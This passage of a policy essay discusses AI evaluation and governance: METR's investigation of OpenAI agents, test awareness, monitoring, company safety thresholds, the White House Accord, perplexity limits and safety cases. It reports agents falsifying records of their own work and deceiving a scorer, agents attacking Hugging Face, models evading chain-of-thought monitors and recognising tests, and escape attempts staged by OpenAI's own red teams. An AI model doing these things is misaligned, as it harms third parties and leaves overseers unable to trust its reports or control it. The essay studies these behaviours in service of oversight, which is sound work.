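The agents also tried to change the records of their own work. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The ones it noticed were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. When the agents wrote about tampering, they always discussed deceiving the automated scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators were relying on the same records the agents had tried to change.

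Awareness of a test made models behave better in Apollo and OpenAI's study, but here the agents' beliefs about how OpenAI would score them made their behaviour much worse. So testers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

### What could the investigators see?

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The three did not assess the company's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the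 report notes.

In the Hindustan Times, Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, writes that the investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved. She is right about the model, although OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. "Struggled" is a bit strong. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but later invited the investigators back and gave them a much broader set. METR describes the company as very forthcoming.

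A bigger weakness is that nobody could read so much material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, analyse most of them. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The main events are well supported, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on Sol's summaries, so it deserves less confidence.

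### What can testers do about it?

When METR assessed Sol, it found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR warned that it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which showed far fewer faults than Sol.

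An obvious objection to this reasoning is that if misbehaviour is a bad sign and good behaviour may be a worse one, no test result could count in a model's favour. METR answers that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems, because an ordinary test before release can't settle the question. Apollo Research took another approach in a July 2026 paper on reward-seeking. It asked whether models are becoming better behaved or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards, and found that the reinforcement learning companies use in production increases reward-seeking. This supports METR's worry, though it doesn't show that Astra in particular was hiding anything.

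A more realistic test gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Nexairi Mentis, a small technology site, reports that the study found no confirmed sabotage and that the models couldn't reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment. Two of the models often refused to help with the research, which gave them fewer chances to sabotage it. All four models date from 2025, and Astra has since spotted mistakes in another of AISI's simulations. Testers will probably have to keep improving their simulations as models improve.

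Testers with access to a model's weights can also look inside it. If they find the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is close to the experiment the chatbot's tester needed, because the request stays the same while the model's recognition of the test changes. But suppressing internal activity can also damage a model in ways unrelated to test awareness, so testers should compare the result with the effect of equally large random changes.

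A third approach is to build tests from real use, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks. For Astra, a judge model compared each simulated continuation with the original and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI's employees are also unusual users, and the company warns that the results do not directly measure safety for customers.

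A developer can avoid the problem of making tests realistic by monitoring actual use. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, and a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. But that monitor was designed for the test, where many false alarms were acceptable. The system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave successful sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

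OpenAI said in September that it would not let its ability to monitor models decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate their alignment. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi quotes the company's finding that this model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the new model has crossed the limit unless OpenAI says where it is.

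## Can benchmarks and company thresholds replace legal rules?

OpenAI chose to limit how hard its models may become to monitor, though no law required it to. Some people think AI governance should mostly work like this, with tests and company policies in place of the legal rules used in other industries. Their argument has four premises: tests can change faster than statutes, most of the people who understand AI systems work outside government, customers and investors respond to test results, and developers keep their commitments when a model becomes dangerous.

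Private rules would be better informed than legal ones because the people writing them would have more expertise and could act faster. But without a regulator, only market pressure and good faith would make developers follow them.

### Dean Ball's case for private verification

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball gives one of the clearest arguments for relying on private bodies. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He wrote the piece in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone.

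He rejects nationalising the AI companies because a government project would struggle to attract private capital or employ foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of the leading companies' research staff. He also rejects a licensing agency like the one that approves drugs in the United States. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one agency to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. But he thinks Mythos shows that leaving AI alone, as the United States largely did with the internet, is unlikely to work either.

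Ball instead proposes a network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo, that would inspect the biggest developers and check whether their safeguards match their claims. These organisations could also answer questions from federal officials.

He still sees a role for law. He wants a national transparency standard modelled on the laws in California and New York, and public money for CAISI to test models for national-security risks. His objections are also stronger against a single licensing agency than against legal rules in general. A government can divide the work between several regulators, as it already does for cars, aircraft and drugs. Private inspectors come under pressure too, especially if they need a developer's permission for access.

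### Are private tests faster and better informed?

Private rules are certainly faster to make than legal ones. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos to a small group of partners as soon as it announced the model in April. The White House responded with an executive order on 2 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then extended access to another 150 organisations. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer than the order.

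However, a company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can improve one. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Legislators can get some of this speed by delegating, as the EU did when it let the Commission supplement the AI Act's benchmarks without a new law. Slow legislation is a good reason to keep the details of a test out of a statute, but the statute can still require companies to test.

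Most of the expertise is private, but not enough of it to support the argument. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *LLMs on Lockdown* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Where officials know too little, they can hire private experts or ask them for advice, which is part of Ball's own plan. But expertise doesn't give officials the power to stop a release, as AISI's tests of Astra showed.

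### Do buyers and investors reward safety?

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people have done this, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

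This could well happen, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the account is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suggests that some candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. He also objects that to set an example, Anthropic has to compete in building more powerful AI, which speeds up its rivals. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. In September, he also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

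Markets work best when the buyer is the one who would be harmed. A company that buys a coding agent doesn't want it to delete its files, so the company has a reason to compare test results and pay more for a safer one. It has much less reason to pay to protect strangers, such as Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents it had not bought.

Investors don't clearly reward caution either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which says Amodei's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic presumably included this line because a slowdown would matter to investors, who probably wouldn't welcome one. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". If customers and investors reliably rewarded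 safety, a pause to improve it would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position less.

### How do the company thresholds work?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four main thresholds. One covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers systems that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. A third covers systems that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets.

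The fourth threshold is automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, more computation and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. At double the pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

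Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

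When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic follows its own plan, separate from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers provide, among other things, a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, better monitoring and outside review, but does not guarantee that the company will meet that standard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi finds it surprising that Anthropic would not try very hard to do at least what it thinks everybody should have to do.

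Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge it. Anthropic's own officers and overseers decide whether both conditions are met. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the review requirement by letting the trust request a review at other times and approve the reviewers.

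OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

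The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than Rodriguez's interpretation of it as permission to cut corners whenever a rival does. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, at a time when it was falling behind a competitor.

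### Have developers kept their commitments?

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The launch was weeks away, and no regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop it.

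What the decision shows about thresholds is less clear, because outsiders don't know what failure rate would have been acceptable, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had been about to launch something better. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November. OpenAI may have solved the problem in those two months, but the public has no agreed test for comparing the shelved model with the one OpenAI sold.

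Anthropic has also delayed work voluntarily. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research the next one.

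In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge that would have mattered most in a close race. Its policy had committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it could not. The new version makes the strictest commitments depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

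Anthropic didn't break its own rules by doing this, because it had always reserved the right to revise them. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The argument is reasonable, but it undermines the case for replacing legal rules with company thresholds. If each company can justify being careful only when the others are too, somebody has to set rules for all of them.

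Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion. Its policy says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei now wants legislation that would let regulators block models. The voluntary actions of OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show that a company will keep doing so when it expects to lose the race.

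A law can require a company to keep its commitments. California's SB 53, for example, penalises developers that violate their own published frameworks. However, Anthropic says in a footnote that it addresses such legal requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break California law.

### What did the White House Accord change?

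On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of its wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

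The accord could help with the problem of companies judging themselves, because an auditor who reports to independent directors has more influence than one who reports to the team being audited. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a test method. One company could comply by hiring a demanding evaluator for six months, and another by hiring a friendly one for a week. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so their audits may become more consistent later.

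The accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead and police themselves. A signatory could dismiss its auditor and face bad publicity but no penalty under the accord. If it then claimed that it still had an auditor, a consumer-protection agency might sue it for deception, but the offence would be the false claim, not the dismissal. Microsoft trains large models of its own, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

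### The federal tests

The US government also tests AI models under agreements with their developers. According to Jordamøn, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. After Mythos, the White House considered requiring tests before release, and one of Trump's senior advisers compared the idea to drug approval. Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a voluntary review for "covered frontier models".

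Semafor reports that the White House has talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks, and that it doesn't plan to publish the details. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the top American models and leave out cheaper ones.

Critics of the secrecy point out that governments don't use secret tests to approve medicines or check the safety of cars. Semafor's columnist replies that the government doesn't yet have a reliable test to hide. He thinks the framework mainly gives officials early warning of what is coming, which could help with both cyber defence and attack and is worth keeping private.

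The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, but it could publish who makes the decision, what counts as a failure and what happens afterwards without revealing any hacking techniques. Unless it does, the public can't tell whether a model the government has reviewed has passed any test.

A developer could presumably decline the review, or release its model after a bad result, because participation is voluntary. The government can pressure companies in other ways, but in one case it pushed for weaker safeguards. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use.

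| Arrangement | What does it examine? | Who decides? | What if a company fails or withdraws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards | The chief executive and a senior employee, sometimes with the board and the trust | Anthropic can change the policy if the board approves |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
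| White House Accord | Whether a company's own controls work | Each company, with an auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Federal review before release | Mainly the cyber abilities of leading US models | Government testers, using unpublished criteria | No published consequence |

### Could perplexity be a shared threshold?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that every developer could use. The paper concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains the resulting base model further to hold conversations, reason or use tools.

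Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. Their product is 1/4,096, and the fourth root of that is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

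OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that started to solve important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI doesn't state the base. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, the geometric mean probability rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

Pachocki expects more surprising abilities to appear when log-perplexity falls to around 0.68–0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they have made a definite improvement in understanding and monitoring models. On 30 November, OpenAI described perplexity as the most promising basis for shared thresholds when "used alongside other evaluations", and said that the first threshold should depend on how well developers can monitor their models.

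The proposal has advantages over a list of dangerous abilities. Testers can measure perplexity without knowing which ability will appear next, and ordinary benchmarks saturate long before perplexity does. It also improves on the EU's computation threshold in one respect. A more efficient training method may improve a model without increasing computation, but the model's perplexity should still fall.

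### The test text and the tokens

A comparison is fair only if every company's model predicts the same text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI used a snapshot of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. A model that had learned from similar code would have an advantage over an equally capable rival.

Microsoft ran the same test with OpenAI's permission. Its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called its access to the text a special case. To repeat the comparison with Anthropic, either OpenAI would have to share private code with a competitor, or Anthropic would have to let someone else run its unreleased model. A neutral body could keep a secret set of texts for testing every company's models, though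 it would need access to them.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity is comparable only when the division is the same. Suppose two models each give a text of 1,000 bytes an overall probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. The first splits it into 200 tokens, which gives 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 2³ = 8. The second splits it into 300 tokens, which gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 2² = 4. The second model looks twice as good only because it splits the text into more tokens. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which would be 0.6 for both models, though the result would still depend on which text is chosen.

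### What perplexity doesn't say about behaviour

A base model's perplexity doesn't reflect what the developer does with the model afterwards. A company could turn one base model into two chatbots, one that refuses harmful requests and one that helps with them, and the base model's score would be the same for both. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

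Perplexity can also miss large gains in ability. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite being almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4, the limit might have allowed nearly everything that OpenAI built up to late 2025, including its first reasoning models. Detecting that progress would have required other evaluations, which have all the problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

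It is also unclear where to set the limit. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Suppose it falls from 0.76 to 0.68. That removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible value is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. These could be very different steps in ability, and we can't tell from OpenAI's numbers which is closer to the truth. Pachocki admits it was unclear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would be a precaution rather than a known point of danger.

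A limit would also reverse the usual incentive to inflate scores. A company close to the limit would want its base model to score worse, and could choose an unsuitable test text or shift effort to later training, which the measure doesn't cover.

Publishing the scores is useful even without a limit, because outsiders can see whether one company's progress is speeding up. A binding limit would also need a starting level and a date, neither of which Pachocki has proposed, and companies would have to let somebody measure their unreleased models. A voluntary limit would have the same weakness as the pledge that Anthropic dropped, because each company would have a reason to abandon the limit once it suspected that a rival was about to exceed it.

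## How should legal rules and tests be combined?

Legislators could remove that reason by binding every company to the same limit, and at least one developer, OpenAI, says it wants them to. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, adds that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. How good a test has to be depends on these details.

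### Five legal uses of a test result

A law can use a test result to trigger a duty, to decide whether a developer may release a model, to create a presumption that the developer has complied, to inform the public, or to provide evidence after someone has been harmed. The table applies each use to the chatbot from the earlier examples.

| Legal use | Example | How valid must the test be? | What does an error cost? |
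|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a duty | A high score on a weapons test obliges the developer to write a risk assessment | Roughly right is enough | Paperwork for a harmless model, or no oversight of a dangerous one |
| Gating release | The developer can't sell the chatbot until it passes | Very valid, including for real use | Harm to the public, or a long delay for a useful product |
| Presuming compliance | A pass counts as meeting the legal duty unless somebody proves otherwise | Very valid, but only for that duty | Injured people lose good claims |
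| Informing the public | The developer publishes its 95% refusal rate and its method | Valid enough for a fair comparison | Buyers choose the wrong product, though they can switch |
| Evidence after harm | An injured user cites the ten failures in court | Relevant to this injury | Usually one wrong judgment |

A trigger can be crude because it only decides who has to do more work. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than including a harmless one. DeepSeek's models, for example, fell below California's computation threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Using several triggers can reduce this risk. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a 2025 report commissioned by California's governor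 suggested considering benchmark performance and the number of commercial users as well as computation. More triggers will also catch more harmless models, but that is acceptable when the duty is to write a report.

A presumption of compliance is riskier because the people harmed by a mistake had no part in the test. If a chatbot's answer injures somebody and the developer produces a certificate, the injured person has to show what the test missed, probably without access to the model. California has moved some way in this direction. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under the laws the governor signed in September 2026, audits remain voluntary but can help a company reduce its liability for harm.

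The same laws bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, or from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. These rules address bias in the auditor, but an independent auditor can still use a bad test. A presumption should therefore cover only the duty and the version that the auditor tested, and it should lapse if the developer learns of failures that the test missed.

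Courts can use weaker tests because both sides can call experts to argue about them. A test that is a poor measure of general safety may still show that a developer knew its chatbot gave a particular kind of dangerous advice. But a developer who expects its results to be used in court has a reason to test less or write less down. A legal duty to test and keep records would make it harder to do either.

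### Crash tests and emissions tests

Car regulation shows what testing can achieve when a law relies on measured performance. Since the late 1970s, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 mph and published the results for buyers. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a researcher at the agency, checked whether the scores predicted deaths on the road. He found that in head-on collisions between a car with a good score and one with a poor score, a driver wearing a seat belt was 20 to 25% less likely to die in the car with the good score. Few AI benchmarks have such good evidence that their scores predict real-world outcomes.

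Manufacturers also built cars to suit the tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it crashed seven small SUVs that did well on this test on the passenger's side instead, and only one did well. The manufacturers had made real improvements, but most of these cars protected the passenger less well than the driver.

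Volkswagen went further and cheated. In an official emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds, so its wheels turn but nobody steers it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to recognise a test, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

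*The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, examines the case and describes a precedent. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled charges that their engines passed the official test but used less fuel and polluted more on long motorway drives. The main attraction of a performance standard is that it leaves a company free to choose how to reach the goal, but the company only has to reach the goal as the test measures it.

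Volkswagen's cheating was discovered because outsiders could test the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found emissions far above the limit in two Volkswagen models. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests. For AI products on sale, a regulator can likewise test models in realistic use and let outsiders do the same. But universities cannot buy unreleased models, so the law has to give outsiders access to them.

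### Do crash tests work only because we know the physics?

Stanovsky and colleagues object that engineers can extrapolate from a crash test because they know the physics, but that nobody has a comparable theory of language models. They are right about language models but slightly overstate how well engineers can extrapolate from crash tests. Early American airbags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash. Some inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults in slow crashes they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, though airbags saved far more people. The agency learned about the problem by investigating real accidents. It allowed less powerful airbags in 1997, and in 2000 it adopted tests with dummies representing small women and children.

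Knowledge of physics didn't prevent the mistake, but it made it easier to correct. Once investigators knew what had killed people, engineers could change the force of the airbag and predict the effect. AI developers usually can't predict the effects of their changes as reliably. Stanovsky and colleagues have therefore shown that we should extrapolate less from AI tests than from crash tests, and that regulators will depend more on evidence from use. That doesn't mean regulators should do without the tests.

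Their alternative does without them and sorts AI applications into two tiers. High-risk applications, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decisions, would need a human in the loop, and auditors would examine what a system did in use instead of its scores before release. Lower-risk applications, such as summarising tools and image generators, would need only clear warnings, like the labels on hazardous household products. Regulators could assign an application to a tier without keeping up with how the models work.

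The best part of this plan is the audit of real outputs, because it closes the gap between the test and actual use. But the auditors would still have to choose a sample of outputs, decide which were mistakes and calculate an error rate. The audit would therefore be a benchmark built from real cases, with the same disputes over what counts as a mistake. It would also come after the first patients had received their diagnoses.

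Human oversight also has a weakness, because a doctor who has seen a system give the right answer 99 times in a row will probably check the hundredth less carefully. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore call for research on interfaces that keep experts from approving answers without checking them. A regulator could use another test to find out whether such an interface works, by inserting known errors and counting how many the doctor catches.

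The two tiers also leave out the systems this debate is mostly about. People use a general-purpose chatbot as both a diagnostic tool and a summariser, although it is neither. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the danger with models that explained how to commit suicide or smuggle cocaine, and a warning label seems unlikely to help there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no application, because they were taking part in an internal test. The tiers would work better for products with a definite purpose, but a decent performance test is often possible for those anyway.

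### What would a release gate let through?

People often compare AI models with medicines. An opinion piece in Observer argues that developers should be free to experiment in the laboratory, but each model should need a thorough evaluation before it goes on general sale. An invented example shows how much protection this requirement would give.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe. The test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. It blocks eight unsafe models and nine safe ones. Of the 83 models that pass, two are unsafe. A buyer who picks at random from the models that passed has a 2.4% chance of getting an unsafe one, compared with 10% without the test.

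Now suppose the test catches only 40% of the unsafe models, perhaps because newer models recognise that they are being tested.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models blocked | 8 | 4 |
| Unsafe models released | 2 | 6 |
| Safe models blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Safe models released | 81 | 81 |
| Unsafe share of released models | 2 of 83, or 2.4% | 6 of 87, or 6.9% |

The regulator sees only one change in this table, the fall in the number of blocked models from 17 to 13, which looks like progress in safety. To notice the problem, it would have to measure the detection rate separately. One way is to include some models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe and see how many the test catches. With 20 of these, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points for a true rate of 80%, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 40%. But these models may be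 easier to catch than models that are unsafe by accident.

Whether the gate is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The better test stops eight unsafe releases but delays nine safe models, so it is worth using if an unsafe release does more than about 1.1 times as much damage as a delay. For the worse test, the figure is 2.25 times. Even the worse test is easily good enough if an unsafe model could cause a catastrophe. However, this assumes that everybody stays as careful as before. If customers drop their own checks because a model has passed, the six unsafe models that pass the worse test could do more harm with an official certificate than all ten would have done without one.

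But if unsafe models are rare, say one in 100, the better test will delay about 12 safe models for every unsafe one it stops. This is a good reason to combine a gate with a trigger. A cheap, crude test can pick out the few models most likely to be dangerous, so that only those need the expensive test.

A gate also needs a rule about repeated attempts. An unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing the better test. If its developer can resubmit it and the results are independent, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A developer who resubmits a model should have to explain what has changed, and the earlier failures should still count.

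### Safety cases

Passing a test leaves some doubt about whether a model is safe, so a regulator needs other reasons to believe that it is. In several industries, including nuclear power and aviation, the company has to supply those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes adapting safety cases to AI, for both company policies and government regulation.

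The developer of the chatbot might claim that nobody will get usable instructions for a nerve agent from its product. It could argue that the model refuses such requests, that a filter blocks any instructions the model does write, and that the company monitors accounts and closes those of users who keep trying. The refusal test supports only the first part of this argument. If somebody discovers that the model recognised the test, that part becomes weaker, but the filter may still work. The regulator would also want to know whether the filter runs on the same model, because one jailbreak might then defeat both the refusals and the filter.

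Safety cases become more important as models improve. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do harm, and a capability test can support this well. Anthropic has sketched what a developer might argue when it can no longer rule out that a hypothetical model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. The developer would then have to show that the model isn't inclined to do these things, or that the developer's safeguards would hold if it tried.

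OpenAI applied the idea to training in guidelines it published on 29 September 2026. The three parts of the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning, are training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should penalise models that exploit faults in their training tasks, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop if the rate passes a set limit.

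Several of these measures respond directly to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents tried to falsify their own records. They also produce evidence of how the developer conducted the training, which a test before release can't provide. But the guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

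By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to customers. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The weak point is that OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is convincing. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee.

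### Can a safety case become a formality?

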